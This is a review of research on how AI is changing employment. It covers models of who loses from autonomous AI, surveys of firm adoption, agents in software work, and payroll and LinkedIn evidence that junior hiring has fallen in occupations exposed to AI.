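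If autonomous AI has about the same level of knowledge as a solver, some solvers instead go back to routine work because AI can give the same advice more cheaply. The least knowledgeable people now gain because they get better help, and the most knowledgeable still gain because AI can do routine work for them. Whatever its level of knowledge, autonomous AI reduces the pay of people at exactly that level.

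AI that only advises benefits the least knowledgeable workers most, because it helps them with hard problems without competing for their jobs. The most knowledgeable workers earn less than they would with autonomous AI, because they have no AI workers to supervise and may have to compete with AI as advisers. Total output is also lower than with autonomous AI.

This suggests another explanation for the puzzle. The AI assistants in customer support could only advise, and novices gained most, as the model predicts. But an employer deciding how many graduates to hire may be thinking of AI that can do a graduate's work unaided. Ide and Talamàs argue that the experiments may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of autonomous AI.

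The paper also cites a few examples from professional firms. In a 2022 survey, lawyers who worked on mergers said AI had taken over routine work such as document review and left junior lawyers more time for clients and legal analysis. In investment banking, other researchers found that junior analysts had become more distant from senior partners as AI took over tasks that used to involve juniors. The model predicts both changes, but the examples are anecdotal and don't measure how many juniors the firms needed.

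Ide and Talamàs assume in the main version of their model that there is always more useful work than people and computers can do, so nobody becomes unemployed. They also consider what happens if computing power becomes so plentiful that this is no longer true. In that case, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job, and the most knowledgeable people handle the problems it cannot solve. As AI improves, job losses spread to more knowledgeable workers, much as Drago expects. Whether people lose their jobs again depends on how fast the amount of useful work grows.

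The model places people and AI on a single scale of knowledge, so AI that can solve a hard problem can also solve every easier one. Real AI is less consistent, and may write a good legal summary and then make a mistake that a trainee would notice. Rank in a company also does not always match knowledge, since an experienced specialist may have no staff and a new manager may know less than the team.

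### Job postings that point to senior staff

*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) found that senior jobs are the most exposed to AI. The researchers sampled about 9.4 million US job postings from January 2021 to June 2025. One language model listed the tasks in each posting, and another judged whether AI could at least halve the time each task takes, using the same three ratings as Eloundou and colleagues. The researchers scored each posting separately, so a junior and a senior job in the same occupation could receive different scores.

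Average exposure was 0.582 for senior posts, 0.426 for junior posts and 0.381 for intermediate ones. AI could not halve the time needed for 45% of the task content of junior posts, compared with 22% for senior posts. For example, a senior technical consultant's post scored 0.87 because it consisted largely of designing and building software, while a junior shop assistant's post scored 0.07.

The averages in that comparison can also mislead because they cover the whole economy. Suppose office work scores 0.6 and shop work 0.1 at every level of seniority. If 80% of senior posts but only half of junior posts are in offices, the averages will be 0.5 and 0.35. Seniors will look more exposed even though juniors in the same kind of work have the same score.

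The data supplier classed a post as intermediate whenever its wording gave no clear sign of seniority, which was true of 87% of the sample. The group is therefore not a layer of middle managers, and many of these posts could be entry-level jobs that weren't advertised as such.

About half of the gap between senior and junior posts comes from tasks that would need extra software built around the AI. Counting only tasks that AI can speed up without that software, the scores are 0.383 for senior posts and 0.306 for junior ones. The scores measure time saved, which may not mean fewer jobs. Even if AI halved the time a director spends writing a strategy paper, the company might still want a director to choose the strategy and answer for it.

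The timing of the changes is harder to reconcile with Drago's order. From late 2023, employers were shifting recruitment towards jobs less exposed to AI and changing the tasks in the jobs they still advertised. Wang and colleagues found that senior posts changed earlier than junior ones, mainly because employers changed which posts they advertised. This doesn't show that senior staff lost their jobs first, because employers could have produced the same shift by advertising more of the less exposed senior posts instead of cutting the exposed ones.

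### Agents that can finish a day's work

By late 2026, AI agents can often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which makes it much harder to argue that AI can do only simple work. METR (2026), a research group that measures AI's abilities by how long the same tasks take people, wrote in January that the latest models could already do all but relatively few of the tasks in its tests.

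A long task doesn't necessarily require a senior worker. Translating an old program into a newer programming language may take days and involve few important decisions, while an executive might cancel a product in a ten-minute meeting. But senior engineers also spend days writing complicated code, and agents can now do some of that work. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, AI would then be automating both junior and senior tasks.

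Agents may also weaken the advantage that novices had in the earlier experiments. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) covers Microsoft's introduction of agents that developers direct with typed instructions. Senior engineers were more likely than mid-level ones to try GitHub's version, and junior engineers were less likely. In one senior grade the odds of trying it were about 22% higher, but these engineers were no more likely to keep using it. One developer said experienced people could divide work into small pieces for the agent and check the results, but doubted that juniors could do this as well, because they "don't know what they don't know".

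RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, a newsletter article, describes a study with a similar result. An extra 6.6 years of work experience was associated with a 6% higher rate of accepting code from an agent. With older tools that complete a line of code, less experienced developers accepted more. Experienced developers might accept more code from agents because they give better instructions or because they check less carefully. The organisations in the study did not have to undo code more often after adopting the agent, which is some evidence against careless checking.

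The results on productivity are less clear. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company, AI tools raised the output of ordinary engineers by 27%, senior engineers by 42%, and staff engineers, who rank above senior engineers, by 39%. The differences between these three grades were not statistically significant. Managers gained most, at about 86%, probably because many had written little code before. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on coding assistants, concludes that junior developers seem to benefit more. Its evidence on senior developers ranges from large benefits to lower productivity.

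If seniors do gain more from agents, the reallocation effect could reverse. Suppose AI automates 20 of the juniors' 100 tasks and makes juniors 25% faster at the rest, as before, but seniors improve so much that the firm gives them ten of the juniors' remaining tasks. The juniors keep 70 tasks, which take 56 hours. Output would then have to grow by 79% to restore their original hours.

Senior workers may not keep this advantage. In Ide and Talamàs's model, workers who know as much as the AI always lose, so as AI improves, the losses move to more senior workers. Much of experienced engineers' current advantage comes from setting tasks for agents and checking the results. In the one-company study, engineers did more reviewing after they adopted AI, but approvals without detailed comments grew faster than thorough reviews. If AI becomes reliable enough to do the checking, companies may need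 fewer senior engineers too.

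## Which companies and occupations use AI, and how much?

People can lose work to AI only where employers or their staff use it. The main official record of how many US employers use AI is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau samples about 1.2 million businesses, excluding farms and businesses without employees, and asks each to respond every 12 weeks for a year. In the winter of 2025–26 it added detailed questions about AI. About 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10%.

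*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of firms were using AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or accounting. The figure rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, because large firms were more likely to use AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 25.0% of firms were using AI by early December 2026 and that 28.2% expected to be using it within six months. The 25.0% figure was 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses had predicted six months earlier.

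Just under 20% of U.S. firms used AI in the spring. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the rate was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees, 32% among those with 100 to 249, and less than 20% among those with four or fewer. It was about 40% in the information sector, 34% in finance and insurance, and 14% in retail. By December, the rate was above 60% among computing and publishing firms.

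Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the firms that had adopted AI used it in three business functions or fewer, most often sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). They also found that 23% of firms said their workers used AI for their own tasks, more than the 18% that used it in a business function. Some employees were evidently using AI before their employer had formally adopted it. In a February 2026 Gallup survey described in Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, 50% of employees said they used AI at work, but only 41% said their organisation had introduced it.

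### The change of question in November 2025

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". A furniture maker that used ChatGPT only to write job advertisements could truthfully answer no. The Bureau then widened the question to "any of its business functions", so the same firm would now answer yes.

The new wording means the new figures can't be compared directly with the old ones. In a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) reports that adoption grew by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, which implies a rate of about 9.6% that month. EIG, a US research group, puts the national rate under the new wording at 17.3%. At the earlier pace, adoption would have grown by less than one point in the two months between these figures, so nearly all of the jump came from the new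 wording.

The break was larger in some industries than in others. In professional services, such as law and accounting, reported use rose by 10.6 percentage points, from roughly 23% to 33%. In manufacturing it rose by 7.5 points, from about 5% to 12%. A chart that joined the two series would show manufacturers more than doubling their use of AI within weeks, though many of them had probably already been using it in their offices.

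Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, had complained for nearly a year that the old Census question missed most business use. *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* puts the share of businesses using AI at 46.6%, based on Ramp's spending data. That is far above even the new Census rate, but Ramp's customers may be keener on new software than the average firm.

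### Why surveys disagree

Other surveys give a wide range of answers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed US workers aged 18 to 64 about generative AI, which creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts. The polling company Gallup asked US employees in August 2026 how often they used AI at work. *Innovation without borders?* (Baumann, Cullen and colleagues) reports on firms in twelve euro-area countries, as part of an experiment on how companies respond to news of their rivals' investment.

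| Who answered | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms, winter 2025–26 | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 18% |
| US executives, November 2025 | Their firm uses any of several AI technologies | 78% |
| US workers aged 18 to 64, May 2026 | Generative AI for their job | 45% |
| US employees, August 2026 | AI at least a few times a year | 53% |
| US employees, August 2026 | AI every day | 16% |
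| Euro-area firms | Any use, however rare | 70% |
| Euro-area firms | Significant use | 9% |

Adoption rates depend on how often someone has to use AI to count as a user. Of the euro-area firms, 30% reported no use, 32% very infrequent use, 29% moderate use and 9% significant use. Their adoption rate is therefore 70% if any use counts, 38% if use must be at least moderate, and 9% if it must be significant. Among US employees, daily use has also grown proportionally faster than occasional use. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* reports that 45% used AI at least a few times a year in August 2025 and 10% used it daily. A year later, the first figure had risen by less than a fifth and the second by more than half.

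The adoption rate also depends on whether a survey counts firms, the jobs in those firms, or the people who use AI. Suppose an economy has 99 firms with 10 employees each and one firm with 1,000. The large firm and 15 of the small ones adopt AI, so 16% of firms are adopters. They employ 1,150 of the 1,990 workers, so the employment-weighted rate is 58%. If 400 people at the large firm and 75 at the small ones use AI, then 24% of all workers use it.

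The real US economy is similarly lopsided. Allen reports that firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms and have 56% of the jobs. The executives' figure of 78% is weighted by employment, and Allen thinks weighting is probably the main reason it is so much higher than the Census figure of 18%. But weighting the Census answers by employment raises that figure only to 32%, still 46 points below the executives' figure.

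Differences in the survey questions probably explain part of the remaining gap. Yotzov and colleagues gave executives a list that included image processing, robotics and autonomous vehicles, which may remind people of uses they would otherwise forget. The US figure for language models alone is 54%. Allen adds that senior leaders may feel pressure to report using AI, and that some Census respondents may still think the question is about substantial use. About a tenth of Census respondents said they did not know whether their business was using AI.

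Even where executives report that their companies have adopted AI, they use it little themselves. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Only 7% used it for more than five hours, and 28% did not use it at all.

### Use by occupation and task

Bick and colleagues have some of the most detailed data on what workers do with AI. They showed respondents the ten most important tasks in their occupation, according to O\*NET, and asked which ones they did and which of those AI regularly helped with. The shares below combine four survey rounds, from August 2025 to May 2026.

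| Occupation | Workers who use generative AI for their job |
|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 81% |
| Chief executives | 80% |
| Personal financial advisers | 80% |
| Market research analysts and marketing specialists | 79% |
| Stockers and order fillers | 15% |
| Fast-food and counter workers | 11% |
| Licensed practical and vocational nurses | 10% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 8% |

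AI use was highest for reading documents to gather technical information and preparing research reports, at about 61% each. First-year analysts typically do both tasks, but chief executives also use AI at a high rate, so its use is not concentrated among junior staff.

The researchers call this pattern "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use generative AI, but no task has a usage rate above 70%. People with very similar duties therefore often differ in whether they use it. Workers who have used AI for longer tend to use it for more tasks, so experience seems to help it spread. If this continues, use could deepen considerably even without better models.

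Exposure scores are only a rough guide to how much each occupation uses AI, accounting for between 5% and 53% of the variation, depending on the score. Clerical and administrative workers use AI less than their exposure would suggest, perhaps because they have weaker technical skills or handle confidential data. People with more freedom to organise their own work tend to use it more than expected.

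Clerical workers could lose their jobs to AI even if few of them use it. Bick and colleagues asked people with jobs how they used AI. If a company replaced its receptionist with an AI system that answers the telephone, the survey would miss it, because nobody would be left in that job to report using the system. Surveys of workers are therefore better at detecting AI use that complements workers than use that automates their work.

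Records from AI companies can include work that employees don't report, but they also have flaws. Anthropic (2026) compared what AI could do with what people used Claude for and found that programmers and customer service workers were the most exposed, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

Programs that sort chatbot conversations into tasks usually have no information about the user's occupation. A lawyer revising a contract and a student correcting an essay may both be classified as editing a document. Bick and colleagues found that over 15% of ChatGPT conversations fell under "Edit written materials or documents", a task that O\*NET lists only for occupations that employ 2.4% of workers. When they compared their own task data with data from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, no two sources had a correlation above 0.4. They warn that chat records are likely to give inaccurate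 estimates of how exposed each occupation is to AI. Edlich and Slok used estimates of this kind, which weakens their finding that AI had no detectable effect on employment.

### Automation use and complementary use

Anthropic calls a conversation automated if the user gives Claude a task, such as translating a document, and contributes little or nothing to the work. It also counts conversations in which the user only asks for corrections, such as a more casual tone for an email. In conversations from November 2025, collaborative use was slightly more common than automated use, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026).

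Firms report using AI more cautiously. In the Census supplement, 66% of the firms using AI said it only helped workers with tasks, without replacing tasks or creating new ones. Bonney and colleagues report that 71% of the firms that had used AI to replace tasks had replaced only a small number.

These results are compatible because Anthropic counts conversations and the Census Bureau counts firms. An employee who has Claude translate a letter has automated the translation, but the employer may see this as helping the employee. Anthropic's data also include private use, which made up about 35% of weekday conversations in the June 2026 Anthropic Economic Index, a report on how people use Claude.

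Agents also seem to be shifting the balance towards automation, according to the same report (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic compared ordinary Claude conversations with sessions in Claude Code, a product designed for longer, more independent work. Producing a blog post typically took 13 rounds of exchange in a conversation but only one instruction in Claude Code. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average on a five-point scale of how much Claude decided for itself. About two thirds of that difference arose because people delegated more when doing the same kinds of work, and the rest because they were producing different things.

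Users stayed more involved when they used Claude for tasks from higher-paid occupations. Claude wrote about a third more per reply than it did for tasks from low-paid occupations, but users also took about 50% more turns. Anthropic argues that this looks more like helping workers than displacing them. However, Anthropic inferred the occupation from the task, so it is unclear how many of these users were senior staff.

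Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 regular Claude users. People in their first year of work thought AI could do more of their tasks than people with at least 15 years' experience did, by roughly 10 percentage points. Only 10% of respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but over a third thought a junior colleague had a more than 60% chance of losing theirs in that time. These fears are weak evidence about employers' plans, partly because 30% of respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which account for 4% of US jobs.

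### What adopters report about staffing

AI had reduced employment at only 2% of firms in the Census supplement. Bonney and colleagues found that these reductions were more common where firms used AI in more business functions or invested more in adapting their operations to it. Once they accounted for both factors, workers' use of AI for their own tasks was not significantly linked to job cuts.

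Suppose 200 employees at an insurance company use a chatbot to draft emails. Each saves a little time, but nobody loses their job. A second insurer connects AI to its claims, billing and customer service systems, so that employees no longer handle many of the cases. The Census results suggest that the second company is more likely to reduce its staff. But integrating AI may not cause the cuts, because a company that already wanted to save money might both integrate AI and cut staff.

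Executives report similarly small effects so far. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, over 90% said AI had not changed employment at their firm in the past three years. On average, they expected it to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three, and US executives expected a 1.2% reduction. UK firms that foresaw cuts expected to make about two thirds of them by hiring fewer people. US employees, by contrast, expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

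Such forecasts have been too high before. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount over the following year. A year later, only 14% reported a reduction, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026). Even so, 39% now expect a reduction in the coming year, 43% expect little or no change and 10% expect an increase.

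Surveys of harder-hit industries find larger effects. In Morgan Stanley's *AI's Impact Accelerates*, companies report that their headcount fell by a net 4% on average over 12 months and their productivity rose by 11.5%. The bank chose the five sectors it thought AI would affect most, so these figures are weak evidence about the rest of the economy. In an S&P Global survey of private-sector firms worldwide, the share reporting AI-related job losses was 5 percentage points higher than the share reporting gains. These shares count firms, each of which may have lost or gained very few jobs.

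Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs has also found, using official data, that payrolls outside manufacturing have grown more slowly in the industries that use AI most. Goldman calls the relationship statistically significant, but these industries may also differ in other ways, such as how much they hired during the pandemic.

### Less hiring without a fall in headcount

Interviews with companies help explain why so few report a fall in employment. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude. Neely (2026) reports in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that two thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the post. Most of the reductions in hiring came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would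 once have needed, and about a third came from leaving posts empty after people resigned.

A growing company can therefore hire less without shrinking. If it had planned to expand from 1,000 employees to 1,150 but stops at 1,050 because of AI, it has cancelled 100 posts. It might still reasonably answer no if asked whether AI had reduced its employment.

Some of the changes were large. One company cut its planned hiring of document reviewers by more than 90% after introducing an AI agent that checked documents against its approval rules. Another decided it could manage without junior analysts because executives could now use AI to query its databases themselves. The second case is close to what Drago predicts, although here executives took over the juniors' work using AI.

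Anthropic chose the companies for their variety, and *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) notes that they are not a representative sample. The companies are also Anthropic's customers and may be more enthusiastic about AI than most employers. The interviews show how companies can reduce hiring without layoffs, but not how many companies in the wider economy are doing so.

### Effects on profit

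Workers often say AI makes them more productive, but fewer companies see a difference in their profits. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), eight in ten respondents said AI had improved their own productivity. Only 37% attributed any of their organisation's earnings before interest and tax to AI, almost the same share as a year earlier, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed, 89% saw no effect from AI on sales per employee over the past three years.

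Bonney and colleagues did find that firms using AI more broadly tended to perform better commercially, but successful firms may have more money to spend on new technology. The weak profit figures also matter for Drago's account of competition, because a company under pressure to copy its rivals' use of AI would normally see those rivals making money from it.

### How far large employers have gone

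Large employers are more likely to use AI than small ones, but few seem to have reorganised around it. In the winter of 2025–26, AI use was most common in information, professional services and finance, where 50% to 60% of very large firms used it. By December 2026, more than half of workplaces with over 250 employees expected to be using AI within six months. A firm counts towards these figures even if only its marketing department uses AI.

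According to the staffing reports, the more advanced adopters have reached the stage where Drago expects firms to hire fewer people, well before they dismiss whole layers of staff. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, larger UK firms expected deeper cuts than smaller ones. But the surveys rarely show which layers firms are hiring fewer people into, so the slowdown could affect experienced staff as well as graduates.

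Anthropic uses AI much more than most employers. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) calculated that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Employees were producing more code, closing more sales and processing more contracts. Hiring managers had begun to give more weight to judgement and the ability to work independently, and less to technical expertise.

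Junior posts made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring than before, though in a fast-growing company the number of juniors hired can still rise if senior hiring rises faster. People also remained a bottleneck. Even employees outside technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so they built tools to keep track of the agents' work.

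## Are junior workers already losing out?

Payroll records show that US employers have been hiring fewer young people into the occupations most exposed to AI. It is less clear how much of the decline is due to AI, and studies that follow individual firms give conflicting results.

### The ADP payroll records

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for firms that employ over 26 million US workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first published their study of these records in August 2025 and revised it in August 2026. They follow the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and count full-time staff under 70, which gives them between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. They work out each person's occupation from the job title. About 30% of the titles are missing, so they fill in what they can from the same person's other records.

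The researchers follow a fixed set of firms so that ADP gaining or losing customers doesn't look like a change in employment. This leaves out firms that opened or closed during the period, but the results are similar when the researchers include them. Compared with the US economy, the sample has too many large firms, manufacturers and people in exposed occupations, and too few shops and restaurants.

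The researchers rank occupations by the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues and divide them into five groups. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4%. These figures show no sign of job losses across the whole economy.

### How the 19% is calculated

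The picture is different for workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Suppose each of these groups had 1,000 young workers in November 2022. By June 2026 there would be 890 in the more exposed occupations and 1,100 in the less exposed ones. The more exposed group would be 210 workers short of where it would be if it had kept pace, and 210 is 19% of 1,100:

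shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 0.19

Nearly half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so the figure is not a fall in employment. If those jobs grew for a reason unrelated to AI, such as rising demand for home health aides, the 19% would overstate what young people in exposed occupations have lost.

The more exposed occupations provided about 57% of this age group's jobs in November 2022, so an 11% decline there reduced the group's total employment by about 6%. Growth in other occupations made up for most of this, and the total fell by only 1.9%. Employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11% among people aged 35 to 40.

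Older workers in the same exposed occupations did not fall behind. In the two most exposed fifths of occupations, employment of people aged 35 to 49 rose by about 10%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared the most exposed fifth with the least exposed. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth. The difference was 5 points among those aged 26 to 30, which is not statistically significant, and there was no difference among those aged 35 to 40.

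This comparison helps to rule out an ordinary industry slump. If customers were simply buying less software, employers would probably need fewer 45-year-old programmers as well as fewer 23-year-old ones. But the study measures age, not rank, so a 45-year-old who retrains and starts over in an entry-level job counts as an experienced worker.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where the researchers work, now updates the main figures every month on a public dashboard. In the July 2026 update, employment of software developers and customer service representatives aged 22 to 25 had fallen substantially, while employment of those aged 35 and over had risen in both jobs. Age made little difference among stock clerks, whose work is much less exposed to AI, and the youngest workers had gained the most among home health aides.

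The dashboard also shows that in the most exposed fifth of occupations, employment of women aged 22 to 25 has shrunk by 4.5% a year since November 2022, compared with 2.5% a year for men of the same age. Young women's employment has also grown more slowly than young men's in the least exposed fifth, so AI may not explain the difference between men and women within each exposure group. The Lab puts more weight on the fact that about 44% of women in the sample work in the most exposed fifth, compared with 32% of men.

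### Fewer hires rather than more departures

Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated hiring and separation rates from who joined and left each firm's payroll. Both rates have fallen since 2022 for all ages and all levels of exposure. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in jobs with little exposure, so departures can't explain the gap. The likely explanation is hiring, because the two groups' hiring rates diverged after 2022.

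This fits Drago's prediction that hiring will fall before firing starts. However, a general slowdown in hiring could produce some of the same pattern. Many exposed jobs require a degree, so people enter them at 22 or later, and the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in them depends heavily on that year's hiring. A warehouse may have hired its 22-year-olds at 18, so if every employer halved its hiring, the number of young analysts would fall faster than the number of young warehouse workers, even without AI. The researchers reply that they find a similar gap in occupations that few graduates enter, and among workers aged 18 to 21.

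How people use AI in an occupation also seems to matter. The researchers used Anthropic's data to measure automation use and complementary use of Claude in each occupation. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less where automation use was one standard deviation higher, and this effect shrank steadily with age. Complementary use had no clear effect on young workers, but employment of workers aged 41 to 49 grew about 2 points more where it was higher. A recession or a rise in interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern.

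In the states where people use Claude most, employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 19%, and the fall was smallest in the states where people use it least. This is weaker evidence that AI is the cause, because the states that use AI most may also have more technology companies, which could have cut hiring for other reasons.

Pay has changed much less than employment. Young workers' base salaries have followed similar paths in occupations more and less exposed to AI. This may be because employers are slow to change salaries, or because AI is lowering the value of some skills and raising that of others. The records also leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which make up a large part of pay in some of the most exposed jobs.

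### Why earlier versions gave 13% and 16%

Earlier versions of the study emphasised most a different calculation, which compared young workers in more and less exposed occupations at the same firm. This removes the effect of anything that changes a firm's overall hiring in a given month, such as losing a big contract. The estimated relative decline was 13% with data up to July 2025 and 16% with data up to September 2025.

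The 2026 revision leads with the simple comparison because it requires no modelling choices. On that measure, the shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. That is an increase of four percentage points, not the six a reader might get by subtracting 13 from 19.

The new headline figure is easier to understand, but it draws attention away from a result that has weakened. Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved how they match job titles to occupations, which changed the within-firm estimates more than the simple comparison. Under the original rules on which firms to include, they now find a decline of about 5% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, which is less than half their earlier estimate and no longer statistically significant. The decline in the second most exposed fifth is about 12% and still significant.

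When they include more firms, the declines are about 7% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 11% in the next fifth, and both are significant. But if exposure to AI were driving the decline, we would expect the most exposed occupations to show the larger fall. Summarising the revision in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say that the sensitivity of these estimates raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI has caused.

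### Other possible causes

Of the alternative explanations, education weakens the findings most. Graduates make up no more than 35% of the workforce in any occupation in the least exposed fifth, so comparing exposed with unexposed occupations partly means comparing graduates with other workers. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths fell from 18 points to 9 and was only marginally significant. In another version of their sample, the gap fell from 19 points to 6, which could easily be due to chance.

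Graduates may be having a hard time for reasons unrelated to AI, such as school and university closures during the pandemic, which may have left them less well prepared. In that case the smaller figure is the better one. But language models are good at the codified knowledge that universities teach, so removing the effect of education may also remove part of the effect of AI. The researchers treat the two figures as a range. They also find the gap in occupations with few graduates, where it extends to workers up to the age of 30.

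Employment in exposed and unexposed jobs was already diverging before ChatGPT. Office workers kept their jobs more easily than waiters and shop staff in 2020, so employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and the middle of 2020. That gain had roughly disappeared by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and the most exposed occupations have since lost about another 17 points. If the decline were only a return to pre-pandemic levels, it should have stopped in late 2022, but it has continued for more than three years since.

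Some economists blame interest rates, which the US Federal Reserve started raising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, reply that the jobs most exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for instance, depends heavily on borrowing but has little exposure to AI. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity hardly changed the 18-point gap. The measure of sensitivity is imperfect because it uses data from before 2020, mainly reflects goods-producing industries, and does not separate young workers from old. Still, the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

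The same authors acknowledge that the decline in their within-firm comparison only becomes statistically significant in 2024. They think other factors probably explain at least part of the fall in 2022 and 2023. This would make sense if AI had little effect on hiring until firms began using it widely.

Remote work is another possible explanation, because it may make it harder for firms to train new recruits, and jobs that people can do from home also tend to be exposed to AI. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that the link between AI and junior hiring largely disappears once they account for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with ADP's records, the link with AI became stronger and the link with remote work faded. Since the two teams used nearly the same method, the difference in their data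 seems to explain most of the disagreement.

### A smaller gap in national surveys

The ADP figures are also much larger than those from the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth by 13 points in the ADP sample and by 2 points in the survey, where the margin of error includes zero.

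Most of the disagreement comes from education, health care and public administration, where ADP's records show young workers in exposed occupations falling 7 points behind, while the survey shows them pulling 25 points ahead. In professional services, information and finance, the two sources nearly agree, with a gap of 23 points in ADP's records and 21 points in the survey. Part of the disagreement may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights the 2024 answers to represent the population. Without weighting, the survey's overall gap is about 5 points.

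The close match in professional services, information and finance matters because Drago's argument is about large office employers. But the 19% should not be applied to the whole economy. Other researchers have found no systematic difference between exposed and unexposed occupations in the Current Population Survey, but that smaller monthly survey covers too few people aged 22 to 25 in any one occupation to give reliable results. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also point to a 2026 Census Bureau paper by Lee Tucker, which uses official employment records and finds similar patterns by age and industry.

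### Firms that recruit people to bring in AI

ADP's records identify firms only by anonymous codes, so nobody can use them to check which firms have adopted AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger can check this using data from Revelio Labs, a company that collects LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements. The May 2026 version of their study follows about 281,000 US firms from 2015 to March 2025. Revelio sorts jobs into seven levels of seniority using the job title and the person's career history and age. The study counts the two lowest levels as junior, so unlike the ADP study, it measures something close to rank.

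To find adopters, the researchers searched 199 million job advertisements for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering". About 603,000 contained at least one of these terms, and the researchers used a language model to pick out those for jobs that involved building generative AI into the firm's own work. This left about 132,000 advertisements for what they call GenAI integrators. A firm counts as an adopter if it posted at least one of these.

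Only 10,433 firms qualified, or 3.7% of the total, but they had 16% of the jobs. They averaged 546 employees, against 108 at other firms, and more than half were in information or professional services. The method misses firms whose staff use AI but that haven't recruited an integrator. As a check, the researchers looked at how often employees mentioned generative AI when describing their jobs on LinkedIn. By late 2024, the share mentioning it had risen by about 3.5 percentage points at adopters and 0.7 points at other firms.

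The main method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in junior employment at adopters with the change at other firms. If junior employment fell by 12% at adopters and by 3% elsewhere, for example, the estimated effect would be a fall of 9 percentage points. This assumes that without AI, junior employment would have changed at the same rate in both groups. The two groups did move in parallel from 2015 to 2022, which makes the assumption more believable.

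From the start of 2023, junior employment at firms that adopted AI fell relative to other firms, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters for years and continued to do so. Comparing juniors with seniors at the same firm also gives a fall of about 9%, so a firm-wide hiring freeze is unlikely to explain it. Among juniors, employment in occupations highly exposed to AI fell by about 7% relative to occupations with low exposure.

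An adopter of average size has roughly 220 juniors, so a fall of 9% is about 20 posts. Adopters have at most 16% of the junior posts in the data, so if AI had no effect on other firms, this fall would reduce total junior employment in the data by less than 1.5%. The study measures only the difference between adopters and all other firms, which isn't enough to tell whether AI affected those other firms.

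### How adopters reduced their junior staff

As in the payroll data, the reduction came from lower hiring. Relative to other firms, adopters hired 4.0 fewer juniors per quarter after the end of 2022. That was probably around a quarter of their junior hiring, since adopters hired about 30 people per quarter, roughly half of them juniors. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the cut as about 80%, but they compare it with an average of 5.06 junior hires per firm before 2023, which appears to include all firms, most of them much smaller than the adopters.

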